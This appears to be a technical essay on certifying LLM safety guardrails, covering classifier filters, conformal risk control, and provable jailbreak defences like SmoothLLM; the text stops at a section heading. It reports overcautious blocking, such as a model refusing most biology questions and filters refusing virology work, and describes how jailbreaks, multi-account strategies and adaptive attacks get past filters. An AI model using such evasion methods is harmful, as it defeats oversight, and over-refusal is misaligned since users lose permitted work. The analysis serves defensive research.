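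A filter can stop an unsafe reply even after the model has started writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's latest published design, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes, a linear probe, a classifier that takes very little compute, uses the model's internal state to keep a running harm score. If the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of real traffic, the system sends the conversation to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

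People with a financial incentive to break the filters attacked this system and three earlier ones. The researchers recorded a serious breach when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Running cost, relative to the oldest | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
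| One filter that sees both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in cost. In its previous paper, Anthropic reported that its filters added about 23% to the cost of running the model. If the oldest system in the table added about as much, the newest adds less than 1%.

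The gain in robustness is less certain. If the newest system were only as robust as the one before it, one breach or none in 198,000 attempts would still happen about half the time. If it were only as robust as the oldest, the chance would be about 12%. (Both figures treat attempts as independent, which attackers who learn from their mistakes are not.)

The refusal rate of 0.05% is also lower than the 0.38% in the previous paper, but the table lists 0.073% for the researchers' own version of the older system, so the like-for-like improvement is smaller. At a million requests a day, 0.05% is 500 refusals, but these rates include justified refusals, so they don't show how many were mistakes.

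A company that is less sure which requests to block can end up blocking far more of them. Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports how this affected scores in tests by the firm Vals AI. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the system scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered what Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average over all subjects would have hidden the problem.

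In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology filter with more detailed rules on what to allow, and the retrained filter blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. It still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin, along with professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Retraining can also make responses less repeatable over time, because a request that passes one month may not pass the next. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users "may experience more false positives" while the company adapts its filters to new threats.

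### Estimating the risk from the first ten tokens

Most filters label text that the model has already written. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) instead estimates the chance that the finished reply will be unsafe. At each of the reply's first ten tokens, it takes the 50 most probable candidates, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and averages the vectors, weighted by probability. A small language model takes the ten averages and the user's prompt as input and produces a risk between 0 and 1. ProbGuard can therefore take into account that "Sure" was almost as likely as the "Sorry" that was drawn, which a filter can't detect from the text alone.

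ProbGuard learns to predict from the start of a reply how likely it is to end up unsafe. To train it, the researchers stopped replies after a few tokens, had the model finish each one 16 times, and used the share of unsafe endings as the target.

On one dataset, ProbGuard predicted this share for Qwen3-8B with an average squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best of 13 other methods. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 12 and 34 percentage points. The comparison favours ProbGuard because many of the other methods were built to label text as safe or unsafe, not to predict how often an unfinished reply becomes unsafe.

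Measuring how many attacks a filter stops is a fairer test. With no filter on Qwen3-8B, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded on 54% of requests from one collection and 38% from another. With the largest version of ProbGuard, the rates fell to 0.8% and 0.7%, and no kind of attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. With Llama Guard 3, the best existing filter overall, the rates were 3.7% and 1.2%. Each kind of attack was tested on only 100 requests per collection, so one success is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

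The largest version of ProbGuard took about 36 milliseconds per reply in batches of 1,000. The smallest took 13 milliseconds and about 3.3 gigabytes of memory, but let through 2.8% of attacks. These attack tests used only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often ProbGuard would stop a harmless reply. The attackers also weren't trying to defeat ProbGuard. An attacker who knew that ProbGuard checked only the first ten tokens would try to get a reply that starts innocently, although an operator could run the check again later in the reply.

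### When the layers fail together

Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply 1% of the time and a filter misses 5% of unsafe replies. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%, or one in 2,000. That is correct only if the replies that get past the model are no harder for the filter than other unsafe replies. In general,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails})\times P(\text{filter misses}\mid\text{model fails})$$

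If the filter misses half of the unsafe replies the model produces, the combined rate is 0.5%, ten times higher. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is then 99% instead of 39%. A high miss rate on these replies is plausible because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past a filter trained on similar examples.

To estimate the combined rate, a company therefore has to test the filter on replies from successful jailbreaks, not on general harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that a probe and a separate classifier work better together than two separate classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the two classifiers' scores were more alike than those of the probe and a classifier, even though all of them had been trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped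 more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

How the layers are connected determines which errors add up. If either of two filters can block a reply and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies, together they block up to 2% of them. If the second filter checks only what the first has flagged, as in Anthropic's design, wrongful refusals fall but missed harmful replies add up. A first filter that misses 2% of harmful replies, followed by one that independently misses 5%, lets through 6.9%. The first filter therefore needs a low threshold for flagging.

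An attack that gets past several layers of safeguards can also make the model's answer less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that had evaded Anthropic's older filters to ordinary science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

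### Limits on attempts and account bans

Rate limits and bans reduce the number of attempts, $N$, but not the probability of failure per attempt, $p$. When failures are rare, cutting $N$ to a tenth protects about as well as cutting $p$ to a tenth.

A ban can do more than a fixed limit because failed attempts also carry a risk. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, gets the account banned with probability $f$, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

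$$\frac{s}{s+f}$$

With $s$ at 0.1% and $f$ at 10%, this is about 1%, however many times the attacker is willing to try. But an attacker with 50 accounts has a 39% chance of succeeding with at least one. An attacker who finds a working prompt can also share it with people who have never triggered a warning.

The risk of banning harmless users limits how strict a ban can be. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one flag, so banning at the first flag would drive away many regular customers. Banning at the third flag would affect only 1.4% of such users, but it would raise the attacker's chance with one account from 1% to about 3%. These figures assume that flags are independent. A nurse or a biologist whose daily work resembles what the filter is designed to catch would be flagged much more often.

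### Fixed replies for narrow subjects

For a few subjects, a company can write the reply in advance. When a user mentions suicide, for example, the service might always show the same approved message with a helpline number. The text then repeats exactly, and experts can check every word.

The decision to show the message can still be wrong. A trigger that looks for the word "kill" would fire when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process and miss someone who writes that they don't want to wake up tomorrow. If a trigger catches 95% of the ways people express a subject, the model answers the other 5%, and those answers vary as usual. A user who rewords their message can get a completely different response.

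The fixed text also can't be tailored to what the person wrote, so it suits subjects where one message is right for nearly everyone. Anthropic avoids this drawback for blocked biology questions by passing them to another model, but that model's reply is newly sampled and may differ if the question is asked again.

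## What can a guardrail guarantee about typical use?

A company can prove a limit on a guardrail's average failure rate, for example that at most 1% of requests will end in an unsafe reply. The proof needs no assumptions about how the model works, but future requests must come from the same source as the test requests. The limit doesn't apply to individual prompts, and it covers only the harm that the testers' judge can detect. It also stops holding when attackers choose the prompts. If the unfiltered model is often unsafe, a filter can meet a strict limit only by withholding many replies.

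### Choosing a threshold from labeled cases

Suppose a filter scores each reply for harm and blocks those above a threshold. A company wants unsafe replies to reach users in at most 1% of requests. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold so that this limit holds on average.

The company first collects a sample of requests with the model's replies, called a calibration set, and has people label each reply as safe or unsafe. A reply's loss is 1 if it is unsafe and the filter lets it through, and 0 otherwise. The loss can also be graded by severity, as long as it has a known maximum $B$. Making the filter stricter never raises the loss.

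Let $\lambda$ be the filter's strictness, $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ the average loss over $n$ calibration cases, and $\alpha$ the target. The company picks the least strict setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The expected loss on the next request is then at most $\alpha$. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the left side is one more than the number of unsafe replies that get through, all divided by 1,000. If 30 of the 999 replies are unsafe, the company tightens the filter until at most nine of them get through.

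The extra one allows for the next request, by assuming that its reply will be unsafe and get through. Among the 999 old cases and the new one, at most ten unsafe replies then get through. If all 1,000 cases come from the same source, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being one of the ten is at most 1%. (The full proof also has to allow for the company choosing the setting without seeing the new case.)

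This argument relies on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the result for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the setting gets stricter. The result holds even if the filter is inaccurate, but an inaccurate filter will block more safe replies to meet the same target.

The target also determines the smallest usable calibration set. Even if nothing unsafe gets through, the left side is $1/(n+1)$, so a target of 1% requires at least 99 cases and a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

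### Three sources of chance

The result depends on which cases are in the calibration set, which prompt the next user sends, and which reply the model samples. Conformal risk control bounds the average result over all three.

But a company usually calibrates once and then keeps the threshold. In the example with 999 cases, the true rate at which unsafe replies get through averages 1% over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. If no two replies have the same score, the rate is above 1% for about 46% of those sets and above 1.57% for 5% of them.

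A high-probability bound deals with this by limiting the chance of an unlucky sample. The company fixes the filter's setting, tests it on new cases and calculates an upper limit that would be correct for at least 95% of the samples it might have drawn. Suppose a judge flags 10 outputs in a test of 1,000 separate prompts. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate $p$ at which 10 or fewer flags would occur only 5% of the time:

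$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{1000}{k}p^k(1-p)^{1000-k}=0.05$$

The solution is about 1.7%. With no flags, the same calculation gives the $3/n$ bound.

| Guarantee | Calibration or test sample | Prompt | Sampled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Average over samples | Average over prompts | Average over replies |
| High-probability bound | Holds for 95% of samples | Average over prompts | Average over replies |
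| Bound on one prompt's failure probability | Holds for 95% of samples | One fixed prompt | Average over replies |

Neither of the first two guarantees limits the failure probability of a single prompt, which is what matters when a user keeps resending it.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a high-probability bound with a method for generating safer replies. It divides a reply into claims, which are roughly sentences. A claim ends when it has reached a minimum length and a full stop or line break becomes likely enough.

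After each claim, a guardrail model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to "safe" and to each category of harm. If the probability of "safe" doesn't exceed that of the most probable harm by more than a set margin, the system deletes the latest claim and samples it again. With a margin of 0.5, for example, it would delete a claim that scored 0.6 for "safe" and 0.3 for "violence". If the system makes too little progress, it randomly alters the language model's stored internal state to produce more varied text.

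Even without these random changes, the procedure doesn't generally give the same distribution of replies as generating whole replies and keeping only those the guardrail accepts, contrary to one of the paper's theorems. The distributions differ because the system goes back only one claim at a time. Suppose half of all replies open with claim A, after which every continuation is acceptable, and half with claim B, after which the guardrail rejects 90% of continuations. About 9% of accepted replies would open with B if the system threw away whole replies, but 50% do if it retries only the second claim. The final replies therefore contain more risky openings than the theorem implies. The proof of the safety bound doesn't use this theorem, so the error doesn't affect the bound.

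The researchers get the bound by measuring the average risk on a test sample, applying two standard inequalities, and keeping the lower limit. For 10 flags in 1,000, their formula gives about 1.9% instead of 1.7%, because it must also work for scores between 0 and 1. They can certify several settings at once by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among them, so with ten settings, each must pass at 99.5% confidence.

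Kang and colleagues tested the system on two collections of harmful requests with jailbreak text added. It had the lowest measured risk and the lowest certified bound of the six methods they compared, and the bounds were generally close to the measured risks. In another test, they set a target of 10%, and the measured risk stayed below it in every setting. Generating ten replies and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds per request, while the claim-by-claim method took about 7. Storing the guardrail's earlier calculations cut the claim-by-claim time to under 5 seconds.

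### An average limit can hide bad prompts

The proof of C-SafeGen's main theorem bounds only the average risk over prompts and sampled replies, because it applies its inequalities to the mean risk. The theorem as written seems to cover individual prompts, since it puts the risk of the reply to a prompt $x$ below the bound with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ might be 5%.

Suppose 10% of replies have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With a large enough test, the bound on the average risk will be just above 10%. But 10% of replies will exceed that bound, twice as many as the theorem's wording allows when $\delta$ is 5%.

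Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied whether a stronger guarantee is possible. In their example, a doctor predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. A guarantee for every individual would rule this out, but earlier researchers had proved that, without assumptions about the data, such a guarantee generally requires ranges of infinite average length, which are useless.

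Barber and colleagues therefore considered guarantees that hold for every group above a certain size. Their simplest result also applies to filters. If unsafe replies get through in at most 1% of all requests, a group that makes up a tenth of the traffic can have a failure rate of up to 10%. To guarantee at most 1% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of traffic, a company could lower the overall limit to 0.1%. For prediction ranges, they proved that this is essentially the best any method can do without further assumptions.

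A stronger guarantee is possible if the company chooses the groups in advance. For example, it could give each language its own threshold and calibration set. With a target of 1%, each language would need at least 99 labeled cases, which could be hard to find for rarer languages.

### Harm that the guardrail misses

C-SafeGen measures the risk of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the score of its own guardrail model, $G$:

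$$R_G(x,y)=1-G(\text{safe}\mid x,y)$$

The certificate therefore bounds the average of this score. A harmful reply that the guardrail rates as very likely to be safe adds almost nothing to the measured risk.

An imperfect judge is a bigger problem here than in an ordinary test, because the judge is the same guardrail that the system has already used to remove risky text. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful, and its guardrail flags half of those and no safe ones. If the system replaces every flagged reply until one passes, 5.3% of the final replies will be harmful, but the guardrail will flag none of them. A larger test would bring the certified risk closer to zero, but 5.3% of the replies would still be harmful.

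The main comparison in *C-SafeGen* used ShieldGemma as the guardrail. In tests by Eiras and colleagues, ShieldGemma missed half of the unsafe replies, even when the replies were unaltered. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the *C-SafeGen* certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality and coverage.

A company can avoid the problem by using the guardrail only as a filter and having people label the test replies. The mathematics works for any bounded loss, including one based on human labels. If people find 10 harmful replies in a random sample of 1,000, the 1.7% limit applies to harm as those people judge it.

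### How many replies a filter has to withhold

Even a perfect filter may have to withhold many replies. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum for a system that either shows the model's reply or declines. Let $\mu$ be the model's average risk without the filter, $\alpha$ the target for the replies it shows, and $M$ the largest possible loss. If $\mu$ is above $\alpha$, the share it declines must be at least

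$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}$$

To derive this, let $p$ be the share of requests that get an answer. Answered requests contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the original average risk, and declined requests contribute at most $M(1-p)$. So $\mu\le\alpha p+M(1-p)$, and rearranging gives the minimum.

With a base risk of 5%, a target of 1% and a maximum loss of 1, the minimum share of requests declined is 0.04/0.99, or about 4%. Without a filter, 500 of 10,000 requests would get an unsafe reply. A perfect filter would have to decline 405 of these, leaving 95 unsafe replies among the 9,595 it showed.

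A real filter also blocks safe replies. A filter that has to flag 10% of safe replies to catch 83% of unsafe ones meets the 1% target but declines about 14% of requests. No statistical method can reduce the share of declined requests below the minimum, but better filters can get closer to it, and a safer model lowers the minimum itself.

If a model often gives unsafe replies, a guardrail has to withhold a large share of all replies to make the unsafe rate low. In MedPRESS, for example, 50.5% of replies were unsafe, and reducing that rate to 1% would mean withholding at least half of all replies.

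Kotte's experiments tested accuracy rather than safety, on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. At error targets of up to 20%, the best of three methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. In the main run, all 80 met their target on new data from the same dataset. Many of the others could not realistically have been certified, because the models made so many mistakes. On one set of questions, the models were wrong about 80% of the time, so meeting a 10% error target would have required declining at least 78% of the questions.

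### Trading helpfulness for safety

A service can switch to a safer reply instead of declining. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses one model, the Primary, to score candidate replies for helpfulness. If the top reply leads the others by more than a threshold, the service uses it. Otherwise, a safety-focused Guardian, which can be another model or a person, chooses among the replies within that threshold of the top score. Conformal risk control sets the threshold, and the Guardian makes more of the decisions when it is higher.

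They tested this on 3,552 prompts from a public dataset, each with two replies labeled for helpfulness and severity of harm (0 to 3). They kept only prompts where the more helpful reply was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 was the Primary, and the Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label. Excess severity is how much more harmful the chosen reply is than the safer one.

| Limit on average excess severity | Chose the more helpful reply | Measured excess severity | Decisions made by the Guardian |
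|---|---|---|---|
| None (Primary alone) | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 39.3% | 0.379 | 52% |
| 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 72% |
| 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

A limit of 0.30 reduced excess severity by almost two-thirds, but the service chose the more helpful reply much less often. Random selection between the Primary and the Guardian, in proportions that gave the same severity, would have chosen the more helpful reply about 29% of the time, less than four percentage points below the rate with the calibrated threshold.

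The experiment is a weak test of the method's practical value. A coin toss between two replies would pick the more helpful reply half the time, so GPT-4.1 did little better than chance on these prompts. The Guardian also used severity labels that a live service wouldn't have. Overman and Bayati note that their experiments cover only choices among given options and that free text would need a different loss.

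The results also depend on the calibration sample. With a limit of 0.40, the average excess severity over 30 random splits of the data was 0.379, with a standard deviation of 0.064. If the results followed a bell curve, more than a third of the splits exceeded the limit. Part of this variation comes from measuring each result on only 500 cases, but the guarantee applies only to the average, so individual calibrations can exceed the limit.

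### Certifying over a written distribution

When testers have no suitable traffic to sample, they can define the distribution of prompts themselves. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. A tester writes a program that assembles prompts at random from a set of parts. The program draws prompts independently, checks the model's behaviour on each, and calculates an interval for the probability that the model behaves acceptably.

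A program draws every prompt in the same way, so the statistical assumptions hold by design. But the certificate covers only prompts from that program, so the tester has to argue separately that real users send similar ones.

One experiment tested whether two small models would reveal private email addresses when random combinations of jailbreak instructions came before the request. It used ten base requests, with 50 prompts for each. A tool called Beaver calculated limits on the probability that the model would keep the address private, taking all its possible replies into account. Because no replies were sampled, the only randomness came from drawing the prompts.

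Averaged over the ten requests, the 95% interval for the probability of a safe reply was 0.39 to 0.90 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.52 to 0.76 for Qwen3 4B. Without the jailbreak instructions, Llama's interval was 0.18 to 1.00. The two Llama intervals overlap so much that the test can't show whether the instructions made leaks more likely.

Much of this width comes from the small sample. For three of the ten requests, Qwen's interval was 0.79 to 1.00, and for three others it was 0 to 0.21. The formula used here gives a margin of 0.21 for 50 prompts even when every prompt has exactly the same result:

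$$\frac{7\ln 80}{3\times 49}\approx 0.21$$

Fifty perfectly safe results could certify only that the model is safe at least 79% of the time. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 1,000 prompts, even if the results never varied. Averaging also obscures large differences between requests. Qwen was certified to leak at least 79% of the time on three requests but might never leak on the other seven.

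When the researchers sampled one ordinary reply per prompt, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. They attribute the difference to the default decoding settings, which don't represent all possible replies. Those settings could hide rare leaks, but they seem unlikely to hide leaks when three in ten requests each have at least a 79% chance of producing one. The two tests may have counted different outputs as leaks.

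Large effects can be clear in larger samples. The researchers also showed Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, 200 simulated driving scenes per condition and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. The interval for the proportion of correct answers was 0.78 to 0.88 in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain. Wrongly advising against a turn is overcautious and closer to a wrongful refusal, though the paper calls the result a critical safety failure.

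### When future requests come from another source

Calibration on one source may give little protection on another. When Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to a different one, 14 of 16 transfers missed their 10% error target. The new datasets were hard, with average error rates of at least 40%, so meeting the target would have required declining many questions.

Several methods adjust for gradual change. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) weights the calibration cases differently, for example so that recent ones count more. A service can also keep adjusting its threshold as it observes failures. In Kotte's tests on data that changed over time, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 cases, while an adjustable threshold missed it in only 1. But the adjustable threshold did no better than the fixed one on the 16 transfers between datasets.

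*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related method that guarantees a limit on long-run risk without assuming anything about where the cases come from. The limit still allows a cluster of failures before the system adjusts.

These adjustments depend on feedback. Kotte proves that if a system receives outcomes only for the replies it shows, changing data can force it to break its limit. A monitor that also received outcomes for withheld replies did not break the limit in any of the 16 transfers. To get the same feedback for a safety filter, people would have to label blocked replies as well as those that reached users. User complaints are a poor substitute, because someone who wanted a harmful answer is unlikely to report getting one.

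Attackers break exchangeability more directly, because they choose prompts based on how the filter responds. If one rare kind of prompt always gets through, they can send only that kind. Adding old jailbreaks to the calibration set helps against similar prompts, but attackers will look for new ones that beat the current filter.

The average failure rate may barely change during an attack. If attackers send one request in 1,000 and always succeed, an overall failure rate of 1% rises only to about 1.1%. A limit on the average therefore helps control accidental harm to ordinary users, but limiting what an attacker can obtain requires a certificate for the worst prompt in a stated set.

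## What can be certified when an attacker chooses the prompt?

Researchers can prove that a guardrail will keep refusing a harmful prompt under any attack, including ones not yet invented, provided the attacker changes only a few tokens or adds only a short string of text. The proof usually doesn't cover paraphrases, which change most of the words, or a harmful aim spread over several messages. Some published certificates guarantee less than they seem to, because they rely on how known attacks behave or, in one case, on a mistake in a formula.

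### How random deletion limits an attacker

In randomized smoothing, a guardrail decides whether to refuse a prompt by testing many partly hidden copies of it. For a 100-token prompt, it might keep ten randomly chosen tokens in each copy and hide the other 90. A model classifies each copy as one to refuse or one to answer, and the guardrail uses the majority result.

An attacker who replaces three tokens can affect only the copies that contain at least one of them. The chance that a copy contains none is

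$$\binom{97}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.73$$

so about 73% of the copies stay exactly as they were. Even if the attacker controls the vote on all the others, the share of votes for refusal can fall by at most 27 percentage points. If at least 78% of copies of the original prompt voted to refuse, refusal keeps its majority, whichever three tokens the attacker replaces and whatever the new ones are.

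Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved this rule for images. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, with $s$ kept in each copy and $r$ replaced by the attacker, the vote share can shift by at most

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{n-r}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

and the decision is safe from the attacker if its original share $p$ satisfies $p-\Delta>0.5$. The largest $r$ that passes is the certified radius. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, keeping 45 pixels per copy gave about 97% accuracy and a median radius of eight pixels. Conformal methods limit an average over prompts, but this rule holds for the worst prompt within the radius.

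A guardrail can't run every possible copy, so it estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If all 100 sampled copies produce a vote to refuse, the true share is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence. If only 60 do, the lower limit is about 44%, so the sample doesn't establish which vote has the majority, and the guardrail abstains. A cautious service would treat an abstention as a refusal, though it would then refuse some prompts wrongly.

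The certificate guarantees only that the decision stays the same. If the model would answer the plain harmful request, it would also answer the altered versions that the certificate covers.

### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of voting to jailbreaks in *SmoothLLM*. Some attacks add a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request, and the researchers noticed that these strings often stop working after a few random changes. SmoothLLM therefore randomly changes some characters in each of several copies of the prompt, gets a reply to each copy and has a judge label each reply safe or unsafe. It returns a reply with the majority label, and a tie counts as safe.

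The certificate assumes that the attack fails once at least $k$ characters of the added string have changed and works otherwise. If each copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least half of them do so is given by the same kind of sum as for a majority vote over several replies. With ten copies, this chance is 99.4% when $\alpha=0.8$ but 37% when $\alpha=0.4$.

To find $\alpha$, let the prompt have $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the added string, and let SmoothLLM change $M$ characters. Ignoring the few replacements that happen to pick the same character again,

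$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{M}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16, about nine of them in the string. If eight changes to the string are enough to make the attack fail, $\alpha$ is 0.79 and ten copies stop the attack 99% of the time. If it takes eleven, $\alpha$ is 0.22 and ten copies stop it about 5% of the time. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how many changes make an attack fail, which nobody knows for a future attack.

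SmoothLLM did well against the attacks that inspired it. One of them succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, and SmoothLLM cut both rates below 1% when it replaced single characters in more than six copies of the prompt. A version of the attack designed to defeat SmoothLLM did no better. The defence was weaker against an attack written in fluent language, cutting the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

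Ten copies take ten times as many model runs, and the random changes make answers worse. On a test of physical common sense, changing 5% of the characters in 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues suggest recovering the loss by answering the original prompt whenever the result of the vote is safe. But under that rule as written, the model would also answer the original prompt of an attack that the vote had just defeated.

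Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. SmoothLLM makes new random changes to the prompt each time, so an attack that it stops 99.4% of the time has a 47% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts.

### Replacing the assumption with a measured curve

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really fail after a fixed number of changes. On 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed and levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after $i$ changes was roughly

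$$0.292\,e^{-0.376i}+0.013$$

The certificate assumes only that an attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters of the attack string have changed. If a company accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 5%, the curve of attack success against characters changed shows that $k$ must be at least 6. For a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character attack string, with 10% of characters changed, the probability $\alpha$ that a single altered copy stops the attack is then at least about 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies to stop the attack 95% of the time, but by its formula two would be enough.

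Because the curve is fitted to known attacks, the result is a forecast for similar attacks and no longer a worst-case guarantee. In the same tests, an attack in fluent language lost its effect more slowly and levelled off at a higher success rate. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore advise fitting a new curve for each combination of model and attack, and they assume that the attacker doesn't adapt during the vote. But an attacker who knows about the defence can look for a jailbreak that still works when it is full of typing errors, and the old curve wouldn't predict how often that jailbreak succeeds.

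The curve also averages over many attack prompts, while the vote depends on $\alpha$ for the one prompt being tested. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time after six changes. If every attack has a 5% chance on each copy, as the formula assumes, ten copies will stop practically all of them. But if one attack in 20 survives any change and the others never do, that one gets through however many copies are used, and the defence can stop at most 95% of attacks.

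### Checking shortened versions of a prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a certificate for added text that doesn't assume attacks are fragile. The method cuts tokens off the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit $d$, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. If an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions will be the original request, so the system catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests with nothing added.

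This makes the guarantee easy to measure, because testers don't need to run any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the system is certain to catch 92% of the harmful requests in the test collection, whatever the attacker adds within the limit. A small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 plain requests in its test, but with a sample that small, its true miss rate could be as high as 2.5%.

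Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens removed, the Llama 2 version still passed 97% of safe prompts, but those were about subjects like solar energy and the life of Marie Curie. Harmless questions that sound risky would probably pass less often.

The number of checks also grows quickly if the attacker can add text anywhere in the prompt. For a 100-token prompt, the system needs 21 checks to cover up to 20 tokens added at the end and about 1,800 to cover a block of that length in any position. Covering three tokens scattered through the prompt takes more than 166,000 checks.

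### Training a model to read incomplete prompts

Random deletion needs far fewer checks to cover scattered changes, but language models handle incomplete prompts badly. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to make the right safety decision from an incomplete prompt. Their system leaves the operator's instructions intact, randomly hides some of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt, and takes a majority vote of the model's decisions. It used 100,000 copies per prompt to calculate confidence limits, and it abstains when the vote is too close.

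Keeping 70% of the tokens, the setting the researchers prefer, cut the success rates of three attacks from between 69% and 84% to between 0.8% and 1.5%. Accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for SmoothLLM. (Elsewhere the paper gives 67.9% for the same setting and apparently the same test, so only comparisons within one table mean much.)

The paper reports a median certified radius of eight, which is wrong because the method can't certify even one changed token when each copy of the prompt keeps 70% of the tokens. At this setting, any given token appears in 70% of the copies. If an attacker finds one replacement token that makes the model comply whenever that token is visible, 70% of the copies will vote to comply and the attack will succeed.

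The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a copy contains no changed token. The proof correctly shows that the gap between the two vote shares must exceed $2(1-\rho)$, which is equivalent to Levine and Feizi's rule. But the theorem and the algorithm use $1-2\rho$, which is smaller by 1. Even this more lenient rule doesn't give the reported radii. With 100,000 unanimous votes, it would allow at most seven changes at the 70% setting, but one of the paper's tables reports an average radius of 14.6.

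The last column below shows the largest number of changes the correct rule could certify with a unanimous vote and a reasonably long prompt.

| Tokens kept | Median radius reported | Accuracy on general knowledge | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 34.2% | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 56.1% | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 65.8% | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 67.9% | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 68.3% | 0 |

A real guarantee against more than one change requires hiding most of the prompt, and with only 10% visible, the model answers about half as many questions correctly as with 90% visible. A service could avoid much of that loss by using incomplete copies of the prompt only to decide whether to refuse, then answering from the full prompt. The measured fall in attack success doesn't depend on the theorem, so the defence may still work well against the three attacks in the test.

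### Verifying the last layer of a filter

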